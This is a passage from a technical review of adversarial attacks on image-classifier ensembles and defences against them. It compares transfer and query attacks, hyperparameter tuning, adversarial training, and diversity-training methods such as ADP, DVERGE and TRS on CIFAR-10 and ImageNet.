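| What varies | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | +0.8 | −0.4 to 1.9 | 0.204 |
| Optimiser | −0.1 | −1.3 to 1.0 | 0.836 |
| Scheduler | −0.9 | −2.0 to 0.3 | 0.135 |

On FashionMNIST, where the attacks did little damage anyway, all three estimates are within 0.2 points of zero.

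### What "not significant" means with five runs

None of the three effects is statistically significant. If varying the architecture had no effect, an experiment would still produce an estimate at least this far from zero about 20% of the time. This evidence is too weak to claim a benefit, but it doesn't show that there is none.

The intervals are more useful than the p-values because they show which effect sizes are consistent with the data. They rule out a large average effect of architecture, even though they are probably too narrow. If the three voting methods gave nearly duplicate results for each ensemble, the data held only about a third as much information as the regression calculation allowed for. The interval for architecture would then be about √3 times as wide, from roughly −1 to 3 points, which is still far below the 35 points for tuning and divided data together.

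Single comparisons are much less precise. Under the full Common Weakness attack, three nodes score 0.65 with varied architectures and 0.59 without, each with a margin of 4 points. If the runs are independent, the difference is 6 points with a margin of nearly 6, so the true benefit could be close to zero or as large as 12 points. With seven nodes, the difference is 1 point with a margin of 3. Both scenarios started from the same five configurations, so comparing them configuration by configuration might have given a more precise estimate, but Andreina and colleagues publish only the averages.

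The nodes also varied less than the labels suggest. If they drew independently from the list of 13 architectures, all seven would have different architectures in only about 14% of runs. With five schedulers to choose from, at least two of the seven nodes must use the same one. Every architecture on the list is a convolutional network, which builds its answer from small patches of the image. Several are also close relatives, such as ResNet18, PreActResNet18 and SENet18.

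More importantly, all these nodes also had separate data and tuned hyperparameters, so the result shows only that varied architectures add little to nodes that are already hard to attack. An operator with a full-data ensemble can't infer from it whether different architectures would help. Zimmer and Karame therefore go too far when they cite this experiment as showing that architecture, optimiser and scheduler have only minimal impact on robustness. In their own measurements, ResNet18 nodes were almost four times as robust as MobileNetV2 nodes at the default learning rate, so the choice of architecture can matter a lot even if mixing architectures does not.

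### Transfer between pairs of models

*TREND* (Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues, 2020) measured how well adversarial examples transfer from one model to another trained on the same data. It used 40 steps of projected gradient descent with ε = 8/255 and, as in *TRS*, counted pictures that both models labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it.

They first trained ten models that differed only in their random starting weights. Between ResNet18 models on CIFAR-10, about 90% of adversarial examples transferred if the models were trained with SGD and 98% if they were trained with Adam. Across the 90 ordered pairs of SGD models, an average of 8,166 examples transferred, with a standard deviation of 104, so it hardly mattered which random start the attacker or the defender had. This fits the failure of Zimmer and Karame's full-data ensembles, whose members also differed only in their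 random starting weights.

The absolute rates are less dependable. An earlier version of the same paper reported 51% to 57% for ResNet18, using models with a clean accuracy of about 92% instead of 93%. Details of the training or the test evidently change the rates a lot, so it is safest to compare rates from the same version.

Ravikumar and colleagues compared architectures from the ResNet and VGG families, plus DenseNet121 on ImageNet. They concluded that a mismatch between source and target architectures significantly reduces transfer. However, examples built on VGG networks fooled ResNets more often than the reverse, and VGG networks were the best surrogates overall. ResNets were the easiest targets, which Ravikumar and colleagues link to earlier work on skip connections (links that carry a layer's input past that layer). They advise defenders to avoid ResNets. An operator who adds a ResNet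 to a group of VGG nodes for variety might therefore be adding the member that is easiest to fool.

The optimiser also mattered, but its effect depended on the architecture. Adversarial examples transferred less between ResNet18 models trained with SGD than between those trained with Adam, while the reverse was true for VGG11. Examples built on SGD models transferred well to Adam models, but not the other way round. Ravikumar and colleagues suggest mixing the two optimisers for diversity. I doubt this would help much against an attacker with SGD surrogates, who can already fool both kinds of model.

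Some of the optimiser's apparent effect may come from the learning rate, because changing one usually means changing the other. Andreina and colleagues point out that a learning rate of 0.1, common with SGD, makes training with Adam diverge, and their two starting configurations with Adam or its variant NAdam had rates below 0.001. These rates are not directly comparable with SGD's, since the optimisers scale their steps differently.

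The ranking of architecture pairs can also depend on ε, the size of the permitted change. When Ravikumar and colleagues plotted the number of transferred pictures against ε for various pairs, the curves crossed, so the pair that looks safest at 8/255 may not be the safest at a smaller or larger limit.

They then built ensembles from models between which attacks transferred poorly. Their best-known example combines an ordinary ResNet18 with two that first round each colour value to one or two bits. At ε = 0.01, this ensemble was 8.43 times as robust as the ordinary model, but only 1.30 times as robust as the one-bit model. The one-bit model alone was about 6.5 times as robust as the ordinary one, so most of the improvement came from having robust members. The one-bit model's clean accuracy was 78%, against 93% for the ordinary model.

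### Model complexity and transformers

Architecture might also matter because it affects complexity. Demontis and colleagues found that complex models tend to be easier targets and poorer surrogates. Complexity depends on regularisation as well as network design, so two very different networks can be equally vulnerable. Andreina and colleagues object that this work covers only two-class problems, uses attacks not optimised for transfer, and ignores training choices beyond the architecture. These objections limit how far the measurements apply to CIFAR-10, but they don't undermine the distinction between differing from other networks and being hard to attack.

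The networks in *TREND* and the experiment on nodes are all convolutional. A vision transformer would be a larger change of architecture, because it cuts the picture into patches and lets every patch influence every other from the first layer on. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) examines transfer between the two types, which earlier large-scale studies had left out. White-box attacks with limits of 0.031 on CIFAR-10 (about 8/255) and 0.062 on ImageNet were extremely effective against transformers. Any protection from a transformer node would therefore have to come from its mismatch with the attacker's surrogates.

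The transformer test by Chen and colleagues, described earlier, suggests that such a mismatch helps against some attacks but is fragile. Including a single transformer among the surrogates did much to overcome the mismatch once the attack stopped the other surrogates from outweighing the transformer.

### Training the members to differ

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *LOTOS*, tried to create differences deliberately during training. They began by limiting how much each layer of a network can stretch its input, which limits the model's Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input that causes it. If the losses of models F and G both have a constant of at most L, then for an attack of length ε built on F

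|loss of F − loss of G| on attacked pictures ≤ 2Lε + |loss of F − loss of G| on clean pictures

where each loss is an average over pictures. With ε = 0.5 and a clean gap of 0.1, the attacked losses can differ by up to 1.1 if L is 1, but only by 0.3 if L is 0.2. A small L forces the two models to respond alike. This could mean that both resist the attack, so the inequality alone does not predict more transfer. The measurements do show it: as the limit on three ResNet18 models became tighter, each model became more robust, but more of the examples that still fooled one also fooled the others.

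To counter this, *LOTOS* adds a penalty to the training loss. It takes the input direction that one model's layer stretches most, feeds it to the corresponding layer of another model, and penalises a large output. An attacker's most effective direction against one model should then have less effect on the other.

| Three ResNet18 models on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
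| Ordinary training | 95.3% | 30.3% |
| Limited layers | 94.7% | 35.2% |
| Limited layers and penalty | 94.6% | 36.3% |

The attack here came from separately trained surrogates of the same architecture, some ordinary and some with limited layers. The penalty added only about one point, but it helped much more in larger ensembles. In another test, going from three models to nine raised robust accuracy from 32.2% to 45.1% with the penalty, but only from 16.4% to 17.0% without either change. A single ordinary model scored 16.1%, so adding eight more of the same kind barely helped. Variety can evidently protect an ensemble whose members share an architecture, provided that training makes them differ in the right way.

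The middle row fits poorly with Zimmer and Karame's claim that less smooth targets resist transfer better. Limiting the layers should make a model smoother, yet it raised robust accuracy by 5 points, probably because it shrinks the target's gradients. Smaller gradients reduce the damage even when they align better with the surrogate's. Some of the surrogates also had limited layers, which may have affected the result.

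Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also trained an ensemble of one ResNet18, one ResNet34 and one DLA network. Most layers in each network have no counterpart in the others, but the first layers all receive the same image, so the penalty can compare those. The penalty reduced transfer among the three models. The published results for this ensemble cover the individual members and the transfer between them, but not the robust accuracy of their joint decision, and there is no comparison with three networks of the same architecture. The experiment therefore supports the penalty but does not show whether mixing architectures helped. The dissertation *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) restates the method and the finding that smoother models share more adversarial examples.

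### Reconciling the findings

The number of surrogates may explain the conflict. *TREND* attacks from a single model, so a target with a different architecture is always a mismatch. The Common Weakness attack uses several surrogates, and if these include something close to each node's architecture, no node is a mismatch. The transformer result of Chen and colleagues supports this explanation, since one similar surrogate made such a difference. Ravikumar and colleagues found a related effect when attacking ensembles directly. The average gradient tended to follow the model with the largest gradient, and using only the sign of each model's gradient made the attack up to 1.56 times as successful.

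However, Andreina and colleagues don't name their surrogates, so nobody can check whether these covered the nodes' architectures. Their results allow only a weak indirect test, which uses the fact that the cosine component relies on a similar surrogate. If good coverage were cancelling out the benefit of varied architectures, that benefit should be larger against the attack without this component. The benefit is almost the same in both cases, at 6, 2 and 1 points against the sharpness component alone and 5, 2 and 1 points against the cosine component. The sharpness-only attack also used several surrogates, so coverage could still be part of the explanation.

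A simpler explanation needs no assumption about the surrogates. In the ensembles without varied architectures, the shared architecture was itself a random draw from the same list. Suppose, for illustration, that a node's gradient similarity to the attacker's single surrogate is 0.10 if their architectures match and 0.02 otherwise. With 13 equally likely architectures, the expected similarity of any node is

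(1/13) × 0.10 + (12/13) × 0.02 ≈ 0.026

This holds whether the nodes share one architecture or each draw their own. In the rough linear account given earlier, the damage to an ensemble depends on its members' average similarity to the surrogate, so mixing architectures would leave the expected damage unchanged.

What mixing changes is the risk of an unlucky match. With a shared architecture, there is a 1 in 13 chance that every node matches the surrogate. With independent draws, a complete match is very unlikely. Five runs have only about a 33% chance of including even one complete match with a shared architecture, so the experiment could easily miss this benefit. (The real draws were slightly different, because the starting configurations had to pass 90% clean accuracy.)

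The explanation also suggests that mixing architectures should help when attackers know what the nodes use. If attackers know that all the nodes use VGG19, they will train VGG19 surrogates, which match every node's architecture. Against mixed nodes, they would need several surrogates and an attack that makes good use of them all.

To test this, one could attack the same trained nodes in four ways, using one surrogate that matches a node's architecture, one that matches none, a full set that covers every node's architecture, and a set of equal size that covers none. If coverage explains the null result, varied architectures should help against a single matching surrogate but not against the full set. If they make no difference even when the attacker has only one surrogate that matches the shared architecture, both explanations are wrong, and separate data may leave little for other kinds of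 variety to add.

### Practical costs

The main drawback of using different architectures is the extra tuning. If all nodes share an architecture and optimiser, the operator can search once and use the result on every node, which the comparison in the previous section suggests reduces robustness only slightly. If these differ between nodes, each node needs its own search, so seven nodes could need up to 1,400 trials instead of 200.

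Memory is less of a problem on separate nodes because each node stores only its own model. A ResNet18 has about 11 million weights, which take up 45 megabytes at four bytes each. Mixing architectures can also help, because a node with weak hardware can run a compact network. A single machine running the whole ensemble has to store and compute every member, and the slowest network sets the response time unless the service drops it.

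The weakest member is a more serious concern. In *TREND*, clean accuracy ranged from 88.6% (VGG11) to 95.0% (ResNet101) on CIFAR-10, and from 58.8% (VGG11) to 77.5% (ResNet50) on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Averaging seems to make up for most of this difference on CIFAR-10, since nodes with varied architectures lost at most 2 points of clean accuracy compared with tuning alone, but it may not do so on harder data. A weak member can also be easy to fool, as in the ensemble of Papernot and colleagues that did worse than its own neural network.

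The *LOTOS* penalty takes little extra computation, and the added time is negligible when the penalty is applied only to the first layer. But the models have to train together and exchange information about their layers during training, whereas separately trained nodes share only their outputs.

Operators of separate nodes therefore have little reason to require or forbid different architectures. They would probably gain more by testing each candidate network against a transfer attack before using it, given the gap between MobileNetV2 and ResNet18.

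## Attackers who query the model, and the cost of other defences

An attacker who can send pictures to a service and read its answers needs no surrogate, so the mismatch between surrogates and nodes does not protect the service from this attack. Zimmer and Karame found that the low learning rates that hinder transfer attacks tend to make query attacks easier, and then searched for settings that resist both. The search helped the full-data ensemble most, but a single adversarially trained model was still more robust than any of the tuned ensembles.

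### How Square Attack works

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, introduced the query attack that Zimmer and Karame use. It needs the target's score for each label, but no gradients:

1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, move all the red values up or down by ε, choosing the direction at random, and do the same for green and blue.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour, choose a direction at random and set every value in the square to ε above or ε below its original value.
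3. Send the picture to the target. Keep the change if it reduces the correct label's lead over the strongest wrong label, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with gradually smaller squares until the label changes or the queries run out.

Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 0.80 to 0.15. If a new square changes the scores to 0.74 and 0.20, the lead falls from 0.65 to 0.54 and the attacker keeps the square. If the next one changes them to 0.78 and 0.17, the lead grows to 0.61 and the attacker discards it. With the recommended settings, the first squares each cover about 5% of the picture, or 7 × 7 pixels on CIFAR-10.

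Squares suit this search because convolutional networks apply small square filters to the picture, and a square patch completely fills more of these filters than a patch of another shape with the same area. On an ordinary ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, with ε = 0.05, Andriushchenko and colleagues needed an average of 73 queries with squares and 339 with the same number of scattered pixels. With squares, half the pictures took 11 queries or fewer. The attack never estimates a gradient, so it also works on models whose gradients mislead other attacks.

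### Why a smoother model should resist better

Zimmer and Karame base their prediction for query attacks on a bound from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*. Let r* be the smallest change, in Euclidean length, that makes a two-class model give the wrong label. Let c be the amount by which the loss must rise for that to happen, g the loss gradient with respect to the picture, σ the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, and u the direction of that strongest curvature. If a quadratic function approximates the loss well near the picture, then

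(‖g‖/σ) · (√(1 + 2σc/‖g‖²) − 1) ≤ ‖r*‖ ≤ (|g·u|/σ) · (√(1 + 2σc/(g·u)²) − 1)

Both limits fall as σ grows, so when the loss curves upwards more strongly, a smaller change is enough to alter the label. A larger gradient has the same effect.

In the earlier example, the gradient norm is 2 and the loss is 0.105. The label changes when the correct label's probability falls to 0.5, where the loss is 0.693, so c is 0.588. An attacker needs a change of at least 0.29 if the loss has almost no curvature, 0.24 if σ is 4, and 0.13 if σ is 40.

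Zimmer and Karame print a simplified version:

c/‖g‖ − 2σc²/‖g‖³ ≤ ‖r*‖ ≤ c/|g·u|

This version is too loose for their argument. Its upper limit doesn't contain σ, and in the example its lower limit is already negative at σ = 4. The full version does support the claim that curvature makes smaller attacks possible.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tested the idea by penalising curvature directly during training. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, this raised a ResNet18's robust accuracy under a white-box attack from 0.0% to 36.3%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 94.9% to 81.2%. Adversarial training, which also reduces curvature, reached 43.7% robust accuracy and 79.4% clean accuracy.

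However, the bound describes the smallest harmful change, and a random search with 500 queries may not find it. The search's speed also depends on how many harmful changes exist and how steadily the scores lead towards them. The bound therefore gives a reason to expect smoother models to resist query attacks, but we can't use it to predict how many queries an attack will need.

### Opposite effects of the learning rate

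Zimmer and Karame ran Square Attack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with ε = 8/255 and at most 500 queries per image. The table gives robust accuracy under this attack for nodes with i.i.d. data.

| Learning rate | Central model | Seven full-data models | Three nodes | Seven nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 (default) | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
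| 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 0.0001 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The conflict is clearest with three nodes. At a learning rate of 0.1, their robust accuracy is 0.07 against the transfer attack and 0.48 against the query attack. Lowering the rate to 0.001 raises the first figure to 0.66, but lowers the second to 0.32 and reduces clean accuracy by 9 points.

The headline gain of 28 points against query attacks comes from raising the rate from 0.0001 to the default of 0.1, which also raises the three nodes' clean accuracy from 0.75 to 0.92. Better clean accuracy can't explain the whole gain. If every label that survives the attack is correct, 27% of correctly labelled pictures keep their labels at the low rate and 52% at the default. If some of the surviving labels were already wrong, the low rate probably does even worse, because it produces more wrong labels.

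Averaging several models helps against query attacks even when it doesn't help against transfer attacks. At the default rate, using seven full-data models instead of one raises query robustness from 0.26 to 0.40. Dividing the data among nodes adds no consistent benefit. Three nodes do better than three full-data models, but seven nodes do about as well as seven full-data models at the default rate.

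These measurements are also noisy. The default central model has a query robustness of 0.26, 0.28, 0.29 and 0.34 in four separate tables, and the full-data ensemble of seven ranges from 0.38 to 0.48. Both highest values come from the batch-size experiment, so something in that experiment may have differed. Comparisons within one experiment are safer than comparisons between experiments.

The other hyperparameters had smaller or less regular effects. For seven nodes, raising weight decay from 0.000001 to 0.001 increased query robustness from 0.34 to 0.48, and cutting the batch size from 2,048 to 32 increased it from 0.28 to 0.51. Neither change helped the full-data ensemble much. Zimmer and Karame write that lower momentum helps against queries, but their results mostly contradict this. Raising momentum from 0.8 to 0.95 increased the robustness of seven nodes from 0.38 to 0.46, which is consistent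 with the smoothness argument, and only the extreme value of 0.99 reduced it.

On ImageNet, raising the learning rate of a single model from 0.001 to 0.1 increased query robustness from 0.12 to 0.34 but reduced transfer robustness. This trade-off did not appear with five non-i.i.d. MobileNetV2 nodes, where lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.02 raised transfer robustness from 0.12 to 0.54 and query robustness from 0.34 to 0.42. Clean accuracy fell by 4 points.

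### More than 500 queries

A budget of 500 queries is small. Andriushchenko and colleagues allow 10,000, which they describe as standard, and *Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2021) uses 5,000 on CIFAR-10. Zimmer and Karame don't report results for a larger budget, so the best available evidence of how their ensembles would perform under one comes from single models.

Zimmer and Karame's single ResNet18 kept 26% to 34% of its labels after 500 queries, but most of that robustness would probably disappear within the next 1,500. In *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense*, AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) ran Square Attack with 2,000 queries on an ordinary ResNet18, using the same dataset and ε, and its accuracy fell from 95.45% to 0.76%. In *Query Attack by Multi-Identity Surrogates* (2021), Square Attack reduced a larger network's accuracy to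 0.2%. The attack took a median of 119 queries but an average of 366, so a minority of images took many more queries than the rest.

An ensemble that keeps 40% or 50% of its labels after 500 queries may just need more queries to fool. Running the attack on the same nodes with 2,000 and 10,000 queries would test this and require no new training.

AprilPyone and Kiya tested an ensemble against an attack of 2,000 queries, and it kept 93.56% accuracy. But each of its nine models shuffled the pixels with a secret key, and the attacker saw the probabilities of only one model, while a vote of all nine decided the label. The attacker was in effect optimising against one model and relying on the result to transfer to the others. A service that returns its averaged scores gives the attacker much more useful information.

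Returning only labels would rule out Square Attack in this form, but other attacks need only labels. In *Hard-label Manifolds* (2021), label-only attacks with 4,000 queries succeeded on 98% to 99% of pictures against an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, and on about a third against an adversarially trained one.

Attackers can also combine surrogates with queries, which Zimmer and Karame don't test. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), the attacker uses up to 20 surrogates to build a picture, sends it to the target, and adjusts each surrogate's weight based on the answer. Against an undefended VGG19, the first query forced a chosen wrong label 54% of the time, and 50 queries raised this to 96%. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) reports that all its attacks on an undefended CIFAR-10 network succeeded well within 10,000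 queries, although it limited the Euclidean length of the change instead of the largest change to any pixel value.

An attacker who combines queries with surrogate models would gain less from surrogates whose gradients are nearly at right angles to the nodes' gradients. But the ensemble's robustness to the combined attack is at most the lower of its robustness values against each method alone, and it may be lower than that.

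### Searching for a compromise

To find settings that resist both attacks, Zimmer and Karame used NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm for problems with more than one objective. It starts with 20 random combinations of learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size. It ranks highest those that no other combination beats on every objective, then creates new ones by mixing and slightly changing the best. The search ran for five generations of 20, or 100 combinations for each arrangement.

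The search maximised two objectives, clean accuracy and the lower of the two robustness values. If two combinations have equal clean accuracy, one that scores 0.45 against both transfer and query attacks ranks above one that scores 0.66 against transfer and 0.32 against queries. Zimmer and Karame then picked the most robust combination whose clean accuracy was within 5 points of the central model's average of 0.92.

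Each cell gives clean accuracy, transfer robustness and query robustness. The default values come from the learning-rate experiment.

| Arrangement | Default settings | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Central model | 0.95, 0.00, 0.26 | 0.87, 0.51, 0.30 |
| Seven full-data models | 0.96, 0.00, 0.40 | 0.90, 0.47, 0.46 |
| Five i.i.d. nodes | 0.89, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.87, 0.62, 0.44 |
| Three non-i.i.d. nodes | 0.90, 0.21, 0.42 | 0.90, 0.51, 0.47 |

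The search greatly improved models trained on all the data. For five i.i.d. nodes, it added 17 points against transfer attacks but barely changed the lower value, which it was meant to raise. Those nodes were already balanced at the default settings.

Zimmer and Karame conclude that separately trained ensembles benefit most from tuning, but the comparison at equal clean accuracy offers little support for this. At a clean accuracy of 0.90, the full-data ensemble and the non-i.i.d. nodes differ by 4 points against transfer attacks and 1 point against query attacks, well within the noise. The nodes do have the advantage of using three models rather than seven. But the published gains are also measured relative to an average over all the settings in the earlier experiments, including extreme ones that no operator would choose.

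The search also missed some good settings. For five non-i.i.d. nodes, it found nothing with a clean accuracy of 0.80 or more, which Zimmer and Karame attribute to how the classes happened to be distributed. Yet with default settings, the same arrangement has a clean accuracy of 0.88, with 0.47 against transfer attacks and 0.48 against query attacks, about as good as the search's best result. An operator could get most of the benefit by choosing the right number of nodes and keeping the default hyperparameters.

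The chosen settings don't suggest a simple recipe:

| Arrangement | Learning rate | Weight decay | Momentum | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central model | 0.129 | 0.000021 | 0.87 | 1,024 |
| Seven full-data models | 0.145 | 0.00011 | 0.80 | 1,024 |
| Five i.i.d. nodes | 0.0017 | 0.0050 | 0.82 | 32 |
| Three non-i.i.d. nodes | 0.052 | 0.0000026 | 0.91 | 32 |

The i.i.d. nodes combine a very low learning rate with ten times the default weight decay, while the non-i.i.d. nodes have half the default learning rate and almost no weight decay. In all four rows, the product of learning rate and weight decay is between 3 and 370 times below its default, which weakens the implicit penalty on the network's derivatives. As in the earlier experiments, all the nodes in an ensemble share the same settings.

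### JPEG compression and adversarial training

Zimmer and Karame compare the tuned models with two other defences. The first compresses each picture as a JPEG before classifying it, which discards fine detail and, with luck, some of the attacker's changes. The second is adversarial training. Zimmer and Karame print only the differences from their own results, but adding these back gives the actual values (clean, transfer, query):

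| Arrangement | Tuned | JPEG | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central model | 0.87, 0.51, 0.30 | 0.85, 0.35, 0.30 | 0.86, 0.69, 0.68 |
| Seven full-data models | 0.90, 0.47, 0.46 | 0.87, 0.37, 0.38 | 0.86, 0.69, 0.68 |
| Five i.i.d. nodes | 0.87, 0.62, 0.44 | 0.85, 0.63, 0.42 | 0.86, 0.69, 0.68 |
| Three non-i.i.d. nodes | 0.90, 0.51, 0.47 | 0.85, 0.56, 0.40 | 0.86, 0.69, 0.68 |

The last column is the same in every row, so Zimmer and Karame almost certainly compared every arrangement with a single adversarially trained model. That model is more robust than all of them, by 7 to 22 points against transfer attacks and 21 to 38 points against query attacks, and its clean accuracy is only 1 to 4 points lower. It also avoids the trade-off between defending against transfer attacks and defending against query attacks.

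Tuning clearly outperforms JPEG compression for models trained on all the data. For the i.i.d. nodes the two are practically equal, and for the non-i.i.d. nodes JPEG is 5 points better against transfer but worse on the other two measures. Compression needs no retraining, so an operator with existing nodes could try it first. An operator could also combine compression with tuning, but Zimmer and Karame report no test of this.

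### Costs

Zimmer and Karame argue for tuning hyperparameters mainly because it takes less compute. Adversarial training can take up to 40 GPU hours per model, whereas their recommended settings cut ordinary training from 186 epochs to 41.

This leaves out the search for hyperparameters. Five i.i.d. nodes each train on a fifth of the data, so one epoch for all five processes about as many pictures as one epoch of a central model. At 41 epochs per combination, 100 combinations take about 4,100 epochs, or 22 ordinary trainings at the default settings. Adversarial training with ten attack steps computes eleven gradients for each weight update instead of one, so it takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. By this rough count, the search takes as much computation as adversarially training two models, and seven times that for seven full-data models. An operator saves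 computation only by reusing settings that someone else has found, which is risky because of the differences between architectures.

The search is also awkward for organisations that train separately, because for each of the 100 combinations all the nodes must train new models, which are then attacked jointly. Tuning each model independently for accuracy, as in the first experiment, does not require this coordination.

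Adversarial training can take less than 40 GPU hours if it uses a single attack step for each picture. In AprilPyone and Kiya's test, one model trained this way had a clean accuracy of 83.8%, and Square Attack with 2,000 queries succeeded on 33.5% of pictures, compared with 99.2% for the ordinary model. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares fast methods with ten-step training on CIFAR-100. At the smallest attack size, the fast methods reached 22.7% and 22.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 23.8% for the ten-step method. At the largest size, one of the fast methods fell to 0%, so saving time this way carries some risk.

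After training, the ensemble needs more computation than an adversarially trained model, because its five nodes run five networks for every picture instead of one network of the same size. For a busy service, this extra computation could soon outweigh any saving in training.

### The present state of adversarial training

*VanillaBench* (2026) measures how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, its robust models have clean accuracies of 82% to 94% and accuracies of 27% to 64% under AutoAttack, which is a harder test than either of Zimmer and Karame's because it includes white-box attacks. Compared with an ordinary model of the same architecture, the loss of clean accuracy is 4.8 to 7.8 points. Tuning lowered the clean accuracy of Zimmer and Karame's central model by 8 points and that of their full-data ensemble by 6, so it does not preserve clean accuracy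 any better.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) summarises work on CIFAR-10 in which robustness grew with more data and larger models but levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the altered pictures fool people too. Organisations that cannot pool their data would each have to train adversarially on their own share, and would probably get a less robust model than the one in Zimmer and Karame's comparison. It is an open question whether an ensemble of such models would still beat one with tuned hyperparameters, which is the comparison that matters for these organisations.

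## Ensemble defences against attackers who adapt

Separate nodes produce different models because they have different data. Several older defences aim for such differences directly, by training an ensemble's members together so that they fail on different images. Most of these defences looked robust in their first tests but lost much or all of that robustness under more careful attacks. The two main studies on separate nodes report no white-box attacks and no surrogate models trained the way the nodes are, so the newer defence has not yet been tested against the attacks that most weakened the older ones.

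### Four ways to make members differ

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduces adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), a method that spreads out the members' predictions for the wrong classes. For each training picture, ADP takes each member's probabilities, drops the one for the correct label, and scales the rest to a vector of length 1. The diversity D is the squared volume that these vectors span. For two members, D is 1 minus the squared cosine of the angle between their vectors.

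Suppose members A and B both give a picture of a cat a probability of 0.85 for "cat". A splits the remainder into 0.10 for "dog" and 0.05 for "deer", and B into 0.10 for "dog" and 0.05 for "horse". The cosine is 0.8 and D is 0.36. If B had put its 0.10 on "truck" instead, the vectors would be at right angles and D would be 1. Training minimises

(sum of the members' losses) − α · H − β · log D

where H is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. Pang and colleagues prove that the diversity term has no effect on the best solution when α is 0, because every member would then give the correct label a probability of 1 and leave nothing to spread.

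ADP is meant to ensure that an attack that changes one network's answer to "dog" will push another towards a different label. Pang and colleagues tested three small ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 using projected gradient descent, a white-box attack, at ε = 0.01. ADP raised accuracy under attack from 23.4% to 48.4%, and the error on unaltered pictures fell slightly, from 6.78% to 6.56%.

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, change the gradient similarity between members. They add this term to the training loss:

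log Σ exp(cos(g_a, g_b)), summed over all pairs of members a and b

The exponential gives the most similar pair the most weight, so the term acts as a smooth version of the largest cosine. In a test with five ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, attacks were generated on a surrogate ensemble of the same size and architecture at ε = 0.03. Under the most successful of five attacks, the defended ensemble was 50.0% accurate, compared with 8.6% for an ordinary ensemble. Clean accuracy fell from 88.9% to 84.0%.

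The same experiments also tested ensemble adversarial training, in which the members learn from adversarial examples made using a separate, fixed model. It beat the gradient penalty on both measures, with 65.9% accuracy under the most successful attack and 87.9% clean accuracy. Adding the penalty raised robustness by another 5 points but lowered clean accuracy by 3 points.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, work on the features that make each member vulnerable. (Huanrui Yang leads this team, and Zhuolin Yang the one behind *TRS*.) Take a picture x of a cat and an unrelated picture x_s of a truck. The method changes the truck picture, within a limit, until one of the layers in member j responds to it almost as it responds to the cat:

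x′_j = the picture z that minimises ‖f_j(z) − f_j(x)‖², subject to ‖z − x_s‖ ≤ ε

Here f_j is the output of a randomly chosen layer, and the limit applies to the largest change in any pixel value. A person still sees a truck, but member j will probably classify the picture as "cat". Every other member then trains to classify it as "truck", so it learns not to rely on the features that misled member j. The full objective also includes the ordinary loss on unaltered pictures, but the method drops this term in practice, as *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) also describes.

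In an ensemble of three, only 3% to 6% of the adversarial examples that fooled one member also fooled another. The figure was 60% to 70% for ADP, and more than 80% between two of the three members trained with the gradient penalty.

*TRS* trains the ensemble to reduce gradient similarity and increase smoothness, following the transfer bound described earlier. It measures similarity by the absolute value of the cosine, because minimising the plain cosine would push the gradients in opposite directions instead of making them unrelated. To increase smoothness, it finds the point near each training image where the members' gradients are largest and penalises their size there.

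Under 50 steps of white-box projected gradient descent at ε = 0.01, this ensemble kept 50.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 37.1% for DVERGE. With the similarity term alone, it kept 0.0%, so dissimilar gradients by themselves gave no protection against an attacker who had the weights. This matters for separate nodes because Zimmer and Karame attribute those nodes' robustness partly to low gradient similarity.

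All four methods need the ensemble members to train together. ADP compares their outputs on the same images, Diversity Training and TRS compare their gradients, and DVERGE passes altered images between them. Organisations that want to share only final outputs could not use any of these methods unchanged.

### What later attacks found

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) asked whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. They studied three combinations, two of them made of components designed to work together. An attacker who took the combination into account could fool all three with small changes to the image.

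In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen defences from leading conferences, including three ensembles. They reduced each defence's accuracy substantially below its published figure. For ADP, they used the trained networks that Pang and colleagues had released, kept ε at 0.01, and strengthened the attack in stages.

| Attack on ADP | Accuracy left |
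|---|---|
| Original test, ten steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as long | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three random starts for each picture | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining pictures | 5% |
| The different attack, repeated | 0% |

Brendel and Bethge's attack starts from a heavily altered image that the ensemble already gets wrong, then moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original image. Projected gradient descent instead starts near the original and moves outwards.

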